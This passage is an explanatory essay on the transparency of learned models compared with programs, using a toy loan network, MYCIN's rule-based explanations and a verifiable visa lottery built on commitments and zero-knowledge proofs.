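# Whether machine learning models can be made transparent in the way programs are

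## What makes a program open to inspection, and how a learned model differs

A computer system is transparent to the extent that people can find out what it does, how it does it and why it gave a particular result. Over several decades, engineers have developed tools for inspecting ordinary programs. Machine learning makes transparency harder because it produces working software that nobody wrote line by line. Such software now screens loan applications, reads medical scans and holds conversations, and the people who depend on it often want the kind of explanation they could expect for an ordinary program.

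A rule-based system is software whose decisions follow from conditions that people wrote down. For example, a bank's programmer writes a rule that an applicant needs a certain income, and the software checks for it. A learned model is a function whose behaviour comes from fitting numbers to data. Its builders choose a general form with many adjustable numbers, collect examples with known answers (such as past loans and whether they were repaid), and run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers until the outputs match the known answers well. The best-known form is the neural network, which is made of simple connected units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a single number. The weights are the numbers adjusted during training, and once training ends they stay the same for every input. A unit's activation is the value it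 has for a particular input.

People who want to check a program have six main tools:

- Reading the source code shows which conditions the program checks and what it does in each case.
- Tracing a run, by recording every step on one input, shows how that input led to that output.
- Proving a property mathematically, or formal verification, shows that the program meets a specification (a precise statement of what it must or must not do) on every input that the proof covers.
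- Patching a fault, by changing a line and running the program again, shows whether that line was to blame.
- Committing to a version, for instance by publishing a digital fingerprint of the code in advance, lets others confirm later that nobody swapped it.
- Testing shows what comes out for the inputs that somebody tried.

All six are mechanically possible with a neural network too. Anyone who has the file can print the weights, log the activations, change a number or publish a fingerprint, but it is hard to learn much by doing so.

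### One loan rule, written as a program and as a network

Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant's income, in whole thousands of dollars, is at least 30 and the number of missed payments is 0. A programmer can write that as a single line. A small neural network can make the same decisions with two units:

h1 = ReLU(30 − income)
h2 = ReLU(missed)
score = 0.5 − h1 − h2, and the bank approves if the score is positive.

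ReLU (rectified linear unit) returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Both versions process three applicants as follows.

| Income, missed payments | Written rule | h1 | h2 | Score | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 0 | refuse | 5 | 0 | −4.5 | refuse |
| 30, 0 | approve | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | approve |
| 40, 1 | refuse | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | refuse |

The agreement holds for every applicant. If both conditions are met, both units are at zero and the score is 0.5. If either condition fails, at least one unit is at 1 or more, and the score is −0.5 or less. (Whole numbers matter here: an income of 29.7 would give h1 = 0.3 and a score of 0.2, and the network would approve an applicant whom the rule refuses.)

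A person can read this network because each unit has a job with a name. The activation of h1 is the shortfall in income, and the activation of h2 is the count of missed payments. But a human chose those weights with the rule in mind. Training has no such aim. It rewards correct outputs, and many settings of the weights can give the same outputs on the examples at hand. Here is another network, with a single unit:

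g = ReLU(30 − income + 1000 × missed)
score = 0.5 − g

This network gives the right decision for all three applicants above, and for every applicant with an income below 1,030. But an applicant with an income of 1,030 and one missed payment gets g = 0, a score of 0.5 and a loan. If nobody in the bank's records has an income that high, both networks classify every past case correctly, so the records give no reason to prefer either one. With one unit and two inputs, a patient reader can still work out that the network lets a million dollars of income offset each missed payment, which no loan officer intended. The same reader would give up on a network with thousands of units, each mixing hundreds of inputs.

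The one-unit network is also harder to correct. Suppose the bank decides to forgive a single missed payment. In the written rule, the programmer changes "0" to "at most 1". In the two-unit network, she changes h2 to ReLU(missed − 1). In the one-unit network, no choice of numbers works, because a single unit can only separate approvals from refusals with a straight line. A line that passes close to an income of 30 at both zero and one missed payments also passes close to 30 at two, so the bank would forgive two missed payments as well.

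### Examining and correcting

Scrutability covers both inspecting a program and changing it. The term goes back to Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney who worked on software that adapts to its users. Such software keeps a user model, a store of what it has recorded or inferred about each person. In *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces*, Kay (2001) imagined an electronic newspaper called Mynews that picks stories for a reader named Jane. If it offers her an item about a Flipper film, Jane should be able to look up the value representing her interest in such films and the record of what produced it, which might be her high ratings of other children's films about animals or her orders from an online film service. Kay wanted this mainly so that users would feel in control.

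A system is scrutable, in the wider sense of the term, if a person can examine what it relies on and how it reaches a result, and can also correct it. Kay's original definition concerned examination, and later work added the requirement that users be able to modify the model, according to *Connectionist Recommendation in the Wild* (Pardos, Fan and Jiang, 2018).

Pardos and his co-authors also observe that letting users see the contents of a rule-based user model is a policy decision and poses little technical challenge, whereas a neural network often has no explicit entry for "interest in statistics" to display. Their own system used past enrolments to recommend courses to students at the University of California, Berkeley. To make it easier to inspect, they trained the network to predict words from the course descriptions as well as the courses themselves, and used the five most probable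 words as a readout of its internal state. For one economics student, the list included "equation" and "differentiate" in the first year and "theory" and "model" in the last. This did not reduce accuracy. It gave students something to examine, but their controls (filters, declared majors, and a switch that turned off sorting by enrolment history) changed only the network's input or the displayed results, not the numbers in between.

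Rules alone do not guarantee scrutability either. Tutor3, a teaching system from Kay's university, used simple yes-or-no conditions on a student's questionnaire answers to select passages of a lesson, and each adapted page had a link to an explanation. *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization* reports a test in which three of five participants needed help to find the link, and one could not work out how to change the questionnaire answers. The sample was tiny, but the system's builders called the difficulty of supporting scrutability their most striking finding, even though they had deliberately kept the rules simple.

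### What there is to know about a system

"How it reaches a result" can mean several things, and Kathleen Creel (2020) distinguishes three in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm a system carries out, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. In the loan example, someone who has been told the bank's rule has functional transparency. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm, such as knowing that h1 checks the income and h2 the missed payments. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in one run, including the data and the hardware. A log for the applicant (40, 1) showing that h2 is 1 provides this.

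Creel argues that each can occur without the others, and her examples come largely from ordinary scientific software. Cosmologists used two packages, CLASS and CAMB, to compute the same model. They knew what both were supposed to calculate, but coding errors came to light only when scientists on the Dark Energy Survey compared the results. In another example, cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of telescopes on high-altitude balloons and corrupt the data. Reading the code would not reveal this, because it happens during the run.

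For learned models, "algorithm" can mean either the procedure that did the training or whatever procedure the trained weights now carry out. Engineers know the training procedure because they wrote it. Creel holds that the trained network lacks functional transparency. One can follow an image through the layers unit by unit and still not know why the network classified it correctly, or how much each unit contributed. She allows that, at least for smaller networks, people do in a sense know how the code realises the algorithm. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, applies her scheme more strictly and denies structural transparency as well, on the grounds that if nobody can tell which algorithm the network has acquired, nobody can tell how the weights realise it. Both agree that the weights can be inspected. Duede calls networks fully transparent in a purely mathematical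 sense, but still largely unintelligible.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton instead distinguishes three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's numbers and work through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, number and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The third kind, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. For linear models, which add up weighted inputs, one can prove that training will arrive at a unique solution, but no such guarantee was available for deep networks when Lipton wrote. He distinguishes these three from post hoc explanation, in which a separate method produces an account of a decision afterwards. Such an account may be useful without revealing how the model works.

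Both loan networks are simulatable by hand. Creel objects that simulatability is a weak test if it means following one input to one output, since a person may manage that for a few easy inputs and remain ignorant of the rest. The one-unit network is an example. A person could trace the three applicants through it, find that every result matches the bank's rule, and still not know how it treats the millionaire. Lipton points out a problem with decomposability too. In a linear model that predicts flu risk, the weight on vaccination has an obvious meaning, yet it can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also takes account of old age, infancy and weak immunity.

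A system built from rules is not automatically transparent. Lipton argues that an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions) can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Builders of large rule bases found early on that the rules became hard to understand as their number grew.

### What size adds

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network consists of millions of weights. They understood the code well enough to teach it to students, but wrote that neither they nor anyone they knew felt they grasped how the trained network works.

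They also suggest a reason that has little to do with neural networks. Noughts and crosses allows 255,168 games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, although people have long written instructional books about it. Recognising objects may resemble Go. For example, people know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them, along with many other facts that don't follow from any principle. A system that recognises objects as well as people do has to store a great deal of this information. Attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, had generally stalled at around 100,000 adjustable numbers, and nobody could understand the shrunken networks either.

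If this is right, part of the opacity comes from the task. A rule-based system that recognised objects equally well would need a rule book too long for anyone to take in, though each rule would still make sense on its own. Lillicrap and Kording leave open the possibility that someone will find an intermediate language for describing trained networks compactly.

### Programs that nobody can follow

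Some programs are already too large for one person to understand in full. Climate models, which simulate the atmosphere, oceans, ice and land from physical equations, are the usual example. *Multi-model ensembles in climate science* (Jebeile and Crucifix, 2020) puts such a model at several million lines of code. No individual scientist fully understands a model's inner workings, according to Yale Climate Connections' *Why imperfect climate models are more helpful than you think* (2025).

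Kludges, as well as length, make a model's program hard to inspect. Programmers add these local fixes over the years to make the model run, but the fixes have no basis in theory. Creel notes that a model can seem to have a tidy algorithm while its kludges change what that algorithm is. Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, conclude that analytic understanding of these models is "either extremely difficult or even impossible". They define analytic understanding as the ability to tell how much each sub-model contributes to the successes and failures of the whole. The sub-models interact throughout the simulation, so nobody can judge them one at a time. Later parts also come to depend on old fixes, which makes those fixes hard to remove.

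*Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* (Lenhard, 2016) describes a practice that brings these human-written programs even closer to learned models, because modellers fit some of the numbers in them to data by hand. Many cloud processes are too small for a climate model's grid, so modellers represent their effects with a scheme of adjustable numbers, typically more than two dozen, most of which have no clear physical meaning. They tune these numbers by looking at the behaviour of the whole simulation, and errors in one place end up cancelling errors in another.

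The result is probably less hopeless than Lenhard and Winsberg think. O'Loughlin (2023) replies in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons* that modellers regularly find the sources of errors. At the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, a model gave surface temperatures that were too high when scientists fed it new emissions data. They ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and traced the error to the components that produce clouds. O'Loughlin concedes that a critic could object that nobody showed how much of the error came from those components and how much from their interaction with the rest of the model. But that objection would dismiss any diagnosis, and the scientists did find out where to look. It helped that people had divided the program into named parts, including a cloud component that the scientists could vary, and that this division had survived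 the kludges well enough to guide an experiment. Training does not give a learned model named parts of this kind.

Creel thinks big simulations are opaque only because they are large and have been added to over time, so a smaller program of the same kind would be much less opaque. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll goes further and treats inscrutability, even in learned models, as a choice made by the people who build and deploy a system.

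One limit on inspecting programs is mathematical rather than anyone's choice. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, concerns what programs do, not how their text looks. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, such as "never approves an applicant with a missed payment", then no general procedure can always determine correctly whether an arbitrary program has it. Such a procedure would also settle whether an arbitrary program ever stops running, and Alan Turing had already proved that no procedure can. To find out whether a program A stops, one could write a program B that first runs A and then approves an applicant with a missed payment, so that B breaks the lending rule if and only if A stops.

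The theorem rules out a universal checker, but it doesn't rule out checking particular programs. Engineers can write in a restricted language, supply a proof along with the code, or accept a checker that sometimes raises false alarms. The theorem doesn't apply to a plain neural network of fixed size, because such a network performs the same finite list of operations on every input and always stops. A one-line proof shows that the bank refuses every applicant with a missed payment if it uses the two-unit loan network, since h2 is then at least 1 and the score is at most −0.5. The same claim is false for the one-unit network, and the millionaire is a counterexample. For large networks, the obstacle is the amount of computation needed to answer such questions.

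The comparison between programs and learned models entered the discussion of AI safety early. In August 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*. It described what it took to be a common view, that testing a system from the outside gives some confidence in it and that transparency permits further checks. On this view, logic-based systems, whose knowledge people typically write out as precise statements, are typically more transparent than statistical methods such as neural networks. It also noted the limits of formal verification, quoting an assessment that only about a tenth of CICS, an IBM transaction-processing system often cited as a success of the method, had gone through formal techniques.

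MIRI had doubts about its own generalisation. A logical system with 200 rules might be easier to understand than a Bayesian network (a diagram of variables linked by probabilities) with 200 nodes, but MIRI was unsure whether that would hold with 100,000 of each, because a person can at least query the Bayesian network for the probability of a given statement. MIRI was also unsure how much transparency depends on the system and how much on the interface people use to inspect it. That question had already come up in the test of Tutor3, where three of the five participants needed help to find a link.

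## How MYCIN explained its conclusions by showing its rules

MYCIN was a program that advised doctors on bacterial infections. A group at Stanford University worked on it through most of the 1970s. It first covered blood infections and later meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. A doctor typed answers to questions about a patient, and MYCIN printed a list of the organisms probably responsible, followed by a choice of drugs. Doctors often have to treat such infections before a laboratory has identified the organism, so the program had to work with partial evidence. It became a classic example of an expert system, a program that stores specialists' knowledge as rules. According to *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, one part of the program gave the advice, one explained it, and one let experts update the rules.

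The last version had about 500 rules. Rule 009 is typical: if an organism is gram-negative (the result of a staining test) and its cells are spherical, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*. MYCIN stored the rule in the programming language LISP, where the first condition reads (SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG). Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations* how the program turned this into English. Rule authors built every rule from a library of 60 basic functions, and each function had a template with blanks for the names of the things involved. An expert who added a rule built from these functions therefore got an English version without writing one.

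MYCIN applied these rules by backward chaining, working from a goal back to the data. Suppose the goal is to identify an organism. The program looks up the rules for identifying organisms and tries them in numerical order. Rule 009 requires the staining result and the shape of the cells. If either is unknown, finding it becomes a new goal, which may require other rules. When the program needs a fact that only the doctor can supply, it displays a question. Nearly every question therefore came from a specific rule that MYCIN was trying in order to reach a specific goal.

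### Adding up uncertain evidence

The 0.8 in Rule 009 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). Suppose a doctor is sure of the staining result but enters the spherical shape with a certainty of only 0.7. MYCIN gave a set of conditions joined by "and" the certainty of the weakest one, and multiplied that by the rule's own factor, so Rule 009 contributes 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If a second rule supports *Neisseria* with 0.4, the two positive factors X and Y combine as X + Y(1 − X):

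0.56 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.736

The second rule closes 40% of the gap between 0.56 and certainty. Taking the rules in the other order gives the same total.

At first, MYCIN added up the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, then subtracted the second total from the first. Eight or nine supporting rules could bring a hypothesis to 0.999, but a single opposing rule of strength 0.8 would reduce it to 0.199. MYCIN treated anything at or below 0.2 as unknown, so one rule could cancel all the others. From about 1977, the program combined two certainty factors with opposite signs by dividing their sum by 1 minus the smaller absolute value. The same case then gives 0.199 / 0.2, or just over 0.99.

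Anyone could read these numbers and check the arithmetic, but their meaning was less clear. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, most certainty factors combined judgements of probability with judgements of costs and benefits, and some also reflected the author's doubts about the rule. One rule for burned patients suggested treating for *Pseudomonas* and left out several other organisms that can infect burns. Its author gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics, so a doctor who read the factor as only a probability would have misunderstood the rule.

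The exact values of the certainty factors did not matter much. In 1979 William Clancey and Greg Cooper ran ten meningitis cases with the factors rounded to coarser and coarser scales. When the only positive values left were 0.33, 0.67 and 1, the recommended drugs changed in one case. With only 0.5 and 1, the list of organisms changed in nine cases and the drugs in three. The recommendations were stable partly because one drug often works against many organisms. Heckerman and Shortliffe, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, later described the method's limitations and recommended belief networks (also called Bayesian networks), which have a firm basis in probability theory.

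### Asking WHY and HOW

MYCIN's explanations grew out of a debugging tool. Edward Shortliffe, one of MYCIN's builders, added a command, RULE, that displayed the current rule in LISP. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts that the group realised at its weekly meetings that showing doctors the rule in English would partly justify the program's questions. Randall Davis then renamed the command WHY, let users repeat it to see further up the chain of reasoning, and added a second command, HOW.

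Both commands relied on a record called the history tree, which MYCIN built during each consultation. The entry for each goal listed the question MYCIN asked the doctor, the rules it tried, and whether each rule succeeded. If a rule failed, the entry showed which condition caused the failure. If checking a rule created a new goal, MYCIN placed that goal under the rule. MYCIN answered WHY by moving up the tree and HOW by moving down it.

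Scott and her co-authors print a consultation in which question 15 is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the doctor types WHY, MYCIN restates the question in full and then displays Rule 037 in two parts. The first part lists what is already established: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). The second part gives what is still open: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria.

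The doctor types WHY again, and MYCIN goes up one level. It needs to know the organism's identity, which depends on its family, and it displays Rule 003, which connects the two. The doctor then asks HOW 1.3, meaning the third item in the first answer. MYCIN replies that Rule 027 gave evidence of 0.8 that the organism is facultative and 0.2 that it is anaerobic (able to live only without oxygen). Finally the doctor asks HOW 1.1, about the staining result, and MYCIN answers "You said so", with a reference to question 11.

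After a consultation, doctors could also ask about lines of reasoning the program had not followed. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* gives an example in which the user asks whether MYCIN considered that the patient might be on steroids. MYCIN replies that the fourth condition of Rule 543 was already known to be false. In response to a follow-up question, it traces that fact to Rule 395 and the answer to question 23.

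These explanations came from the same rules that produced the advice. If an expert changed Rule 037, both the advice and the explanation changed. But the explanation program could read only the rules, not the interpreter, which was the code that decided which rules to try and when. Programmers had written their knowledge of the interpreter into the explanation routines, so anyone who changed the interpreter would have had to update those routines by hand.

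### A blinded test of the advice

Readable rules would have been of little use if the advice was bad. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked the cases from a county hospital's records. The researchers gave the same written summaries to MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. They also included the treatment each patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per case.

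Eight specialists from other institutions then judged the prescriptions, which they saw in random order and in a standard format. They did not know that one of the prescribers was a computer program. Each judge rated each prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The first two ratings count as acceptable in this table.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to a majority of judges, out of 10 | Cases where a treatable organism was missed |
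|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty members averaged 55.5%. The differences among the ten prescribers were statistically significant overall, but MYCIN led the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80. On the majority measure, it tied with the actual treatment. The doctors who treated the patients got their results by prescribing more drugs. In eight cases they used two or three, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. With only ten cases, the safest conclusion is that MYCIN did about as well as the specialists.

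The judges saw only the prescriptions, so the study did not test whether WHY and HOW helped anyone notice a mistake. A later survey of 200 physicians found that they considered good explanations the most important requirement for such a system.

### What the rules left out

Clancey discovered the weakness of MYCIN's explanations when he built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students. He was surprised by how little the explanation facility could help a student. One rule, for instance, was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under eight. Doctors follow this rule because the drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN could display the rule but couldn't give the reason for it. The reason wasn't in the program, because MYCIN didn't need it to give the right advice.

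When a student typed WHY, MYCIN therefore showed only which rule needed the fact it had requested and what it was using that rule to determine. She probably had a broader question in mind, and might have wanted to know why anyone should believe the rule. Knowing the reason for a rule also helps in deciding when to break it. A doctor who knows that the harm is stained teeth can weigh it against an infection that no other available drug will cure, but she can't make that comparison from the rule alone.

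Clancey reports that when he asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they very often could not, or did so slowly and tentatively. The steps between a rule's conditions and its conclusion are the same for every patient, so an experienced doctor doesn't need to go through them. A justification also has no natural stopping point. Explaining the tetracycline rule soon leads to the chemistry of how the drug binds to bone, though most people are satisfied once they hear that it stains children's teeth.

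Other knowledge was implicit in the rules. One rule began by requiring that the patient be over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition reflects an assumption that children are not alcoholics, though it looks like medical evidence, and putting it first kept the program from asking about a child's drinking. The order of conditions could also express a strategy, such as establishing that a patient has meningitis before asking whether bacteria caused it. MYCIN followed the order without any record of why the author had chosen it. The order of the rules themselves was often arbitrary, since it depended on when somebody had typed them in, yet it determined when many questions came up.

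Clancey showed that some of the missing knowledge could be put back. He described bacterial infection as a standard sequence: an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. A demonstration program related each of MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis to steps in that sequence. For the rule connecting alcoholism with one kind of meningitis, it explained that alcoholics can inhale secretions carrying bacteria from the mouth and throat into the lungs, and that their defences against infection are weak. Although the sequence helped explain the rules, Clancey did not think MYCIN should diagnose patients by working through it, because doctors usually cannot confirm each step and often infer the route of infection from the diagnosis.

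### Keeping the programmer's reasoning

William Swartout met the same problem in a program that set doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in slightly larger amounts. In 1979 he asked medical students and fellows to run the program and say aloud any questions they had. Some wanted to know how it had calculated something, which an English translation of the code could answer. Others wanted a justification. When one asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose, Swartout had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, he observes that programmers need this kind of knowledge only while writing the program, and that it doesn't appear in the code. He compares such a program to a recipe, which a cook can follow without knowing what the baking powder is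 for.

Swartout's solution, described in *XPLAIN* (1983), was to have a second program write the first and record its steps. XPLAIN started with a domain model and a set of domain principles. The domain model contained facts, for example that digitalis makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, and that low potassium in the blood does the same. The domain principles contained methods, such as checking for anything that makes a patient more sensitive to a drug and lowering the dose if it is present. XPLAIN began with an abstract goal and applied the principles to the facts, step by step, until it had working code. A user who asked why the program checked potassium could then get an answer, drawn from the record of these steps, that mentioned potassium's effect on the heart.

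Swartout rebuilt major portions of the digitalis program in this way. The drawback is that somebody has to write down the facts and methods explicitly enough for a machine to build a program from them. XPLAIN also left one kind of question from his trials unanswered. One user of the old program, prompted to say whether a patient's kidney function was stable, did not know whether "stable" covered kidneys that were steadily abnormal.

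### When the rules run into thousands

MYCIN's builders hoped that each rule would be independent of the others, so that an expert could add one without studying the rest. By 1976 some of them had doubts. Victor Yu was writing the meningitis rules, many of which had certainty factors of 0.2 or less and only had an effect in combination. In a series of emails, Clancey objected that two such rules might together produce a conclusion that made no medical sense. Another member of the group, Jan Aikins, wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a rule to Yu's set without making the program worse.

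These problems grew with the number of rules. XCON was an expert system that the computer manufacturer DEC used to configure its machines. Soloway (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, reports that it had reached 6,200 rules after seven years and that about half of them changed every year. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, and DEC was writing a successor in a new rule language designed to make maintenance easier. An engineer could still read any single rule, but it was hard to work out what else would happen if she changed it.

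### WHY and HOW on a neural network

It would be easy to give a neural network its own WHY and HOW commands. A network that classifies photographs might have layers of 1,000 units, with each unit connected to every unit in the next layer. If someone asked how unit 212 in the third layer got its value, HOW would print the 1,000 activations in the second layer, the weight on each one, and the sum of their products. Asking how each of those 1,000 second-layer units got its value would produce another million products. The final answers would give the brightness of each pixel, where MYCIN's would be "You said so". WHY would list the 1,000 units in the next layer that use the value. Every line would be correct, and together they would give complete run transparency.

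MYCIN's method of translation would only partly work for a neural network. A simple network needs far fewer than 60 basic functions, since its units only multiply, add and replace negative totals with zero. A programmer could write an English template for each in an afternoon, but she would have no names to fill in the blanks. The people who wrote MYCIN's rules had named the staining test, the shape of the cells and the organism before the program ran, whereas training creates unit 212 without a name. The two-unit loan network was readable only because a person had designed one unit to measure the shortfall in income. If nobody has designed a network this way, researchers have to look for names after training.

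A complete trace of a learned system's internal processes is easy to get, but it doesn't show what the steps represent. *Scope and Sense of Explainability for AI-Systems* (Leventi-Peetz, Östreich and colleagues, 2021) is therefore not quite right to call these processes "untraceable".

People who ask why a system reached a conclusion may want a trace, a reason or a justification. A trace is a record of the steps. A reason is a condition that the system relied on, stated in terms a person understands. A justification is an argument that the condition ought to count. When MYCIN rejects tetracycline for a six-year-old, the trace shows it testing the rule on the patient's age, the reason is that the patient is under eight, and the justification is the damage to the child's teeth. MYCIN could supply the trace and the reason together because its rules were written in medical terms, but a user needed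 a textbook or a system like XPLAIN for the justification.

Suppose a network learned from past prescriptions and also avoids giving tetracycline to young children. Its trace is a long list of numbers. The network may well rely on the child's age, but it might instead rely on body weight or on whether the child is in a children's ward, and somebody would have to investigate to find out. Keeping a record of how the network was produced, as XPLAIN did for its programs, would not provide a justification either. A training log shows which examples were used, how large the error was, and how far each weight moved to reduce it. The doctors may have been thinking of stained teeth, but the training data would include only what they prescribed.

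## How a visa lottery could prove that it followed its rules

A doctor using MYCIN could ask which rule the program was applying, and the program printed it, but someone who loses a lottery may doubt that anyone applied the announced rule at all. The US diversity visa lottery offers about 50,000 permanent resident visas a year to people from countries that send few immigrants to the United States. Regulations require a computer program to randomly order the applicants from each region, and the State Department selects from the top of the list.

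In May 2011 the State Department voided the results of its 2012 visa lottery. Nearly 15 million people had entered, according to VOA's *US Apologizes for Visa Lottery Error*, and IEEE Spectrum's *US State Department Diversity Lottery Fiasco Root Causes Explained* reports that about 22,000 of them thought they had won. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011) traced the failure to a new computer program. The office running the lottery had used a commercial statistics package successfully for years, but in November 2010 it asked a contractor to write a replacement, and a coding error made the order nonrandom. Of the people selected, 98% had applied on the first two days, and some belonged to the same families. The contractor had tested only the regional limits and the total, which can be correct even when the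 list is badly shuffled. The department ran the lottery again, and a court dismissed a lawsuit by people who had lost their places.

(The lottery is now in dispute for a different reason. The department has not opened registration for 2027, and on October 29, 2026 an appeals court suspended an order to do so, as Rahman (2026), in *Green card update*, reports.)

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), Kroll, Huey and colleagues use this lottery to show how an agency could prove that it followed its rules. They want procedural regularity, which means that the agency applies the same announced procedure to everyone and fixes it before knowing whom it will affect. Some applicants suspect that the lottery favours people the US government likes. Winners may face reprisals from people who take a win as evidence of secret collaboration with US agencies, so the department has a reason to convince outsiders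 as well as applicants.

### Why publishing the source code is not enough

The lottery program appears to take its random numbers from the computer's operating system, which supplies different ones each time, so rerunning it would produce different winners. An official who wanted a friend to win could therefore run it repeatedly and announce the result she liked, even though the published code is fair. If two out of ten applicants win, she would need five runs on average, and a computer can do thousands in minutes. Publishing the code also doesn't show that the department's computer ran it. Kroll and colleagues point out that US election officials have often used updated, uncertified voting software instead of the certified version.

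To check a particular draw, outsiders would also need the list of entries, but applicants do not want strangers to know even that they applied. Replacing names with record numbers creates another way to cheat, because an official could give a friend a winning number after the draw. In other settings, the rule itself has to stay secret. If a tax authority published the signs of fraud it looks for, cheats would avoid them. Lenders treat their scoring formulas as trade secrets, and regulations restrict the disclosure of medical records.

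For a learned model, the source code reveals even less, because it contains only the training method.

### Sealing the procedure and drawing a seed

Kroll and colleagues propose tools that an agency has to build into a system from the start. The first is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The department puts its program file and a long random number, the opening key, through a function that produces a short string, which it publishes. Nobody can feasibly recover the file from the string, and the department cannot feasibly find a different file and key that give the same string. If a court later asks to see the program, the department hands over the file and the key, and the court recomputes the string to check that it matches the published one. The department can seal the list of entries in the same way.

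The program must also compute all its random numbers from one recorded number, the seed, so that the same seed always gives the same winners. But then anyone who controls the seed controls the result. Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) describes a solution for airport searches, in which the security agency commits to a secret number each morning, then rolls dice in public and adds the roll to the secret number.

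A small lottery shows how this works. There are ten applicants, numbered 1 to 10, and two of them will win. The department commits to its program, to the numbered list of names and to a secret digit R between 0 and 9. It then rolls a ten-sided die in public to get a second digit, S. The program computes

K = ((R + S) mod 10) + 1
rank of applicant n = (K × n) mod 11

where "mod" means the remainder after division. The applicants with ranks 1 and 2 win. Suppose R is 6 and the die shows 7. Then 13 mod 10 is 3, and K is 4.

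| Applicant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 4 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 3 | 7 |

Applicants 3 and 6 win. Because 11 is a prime number, no two applicants share a rank, and each applicant gets each rank for exactly one of the ten values of K. Everyone therefore has a 1 in 5 chance. (A real lottery would need a better shuffle, since here applicant 6 comes second whenever applicant 3 comes first.)

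Suppose an official wants her friend, applicant 8, to win. Applicant 8 comes first if K is 7, so once the die shows 7, the official needs R to be 9. Without the commitment, she could announce that R was 9, but she has already committed to 6. She can't move her friend's name to row 3 either, because the list is also sealed. Someone who both knows R and controls the die can still choose the winners, though neither is enough alone. Kroll and colleagues therefore recommend mixing in values from other sources, such as an independent organisation or the applicants themselves. They mention an employee of a US lottery association who went to prison for installing software on the drawing system and using it to buy winning tickets.

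### Proving the draw without opening the list

After the draw, the department can reveal R and its opening key, and anyone can repeat the arithmetic. But the names are still sealed, so outsiders can't tell whether the people who received letters are applicants 3 and 6. They also can't tell whether the department sealed the program it announced, or any program at all.

A zero-knowledge proof can show that the lottery followed its rules. It is a cryptographic proof that a statement about sealed data is true, and it reveals nothing else about the data. In the scheme of Kroll and colleagues, the department makes cryptographic commitments to the procedure, the inputs and the outcome. It then proves that the sealed procedure, applied to the sealed inputs, gives the sealed outcome.

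Many proof systems make this possible by turning a computation into equations between polynomials and testing them at random points. Suppose someone claims that (x + 1)(x + 2) equals x² + 3x + 3. A checker can try x = 5 instead of multiplying out the brackets. The left side is 42 and the right side is 43, so the claim is false. Two different quadratics agree for at most two values of x, so if the checker picks at random from billions of values, a false claim will almost certainly fail. A proof system writes the steps of the program as equations, combines them into polynomials that the prover must commit to, and tests them at points the prover could not predict. The prover adds random numbers to the polynomials to hide the data.

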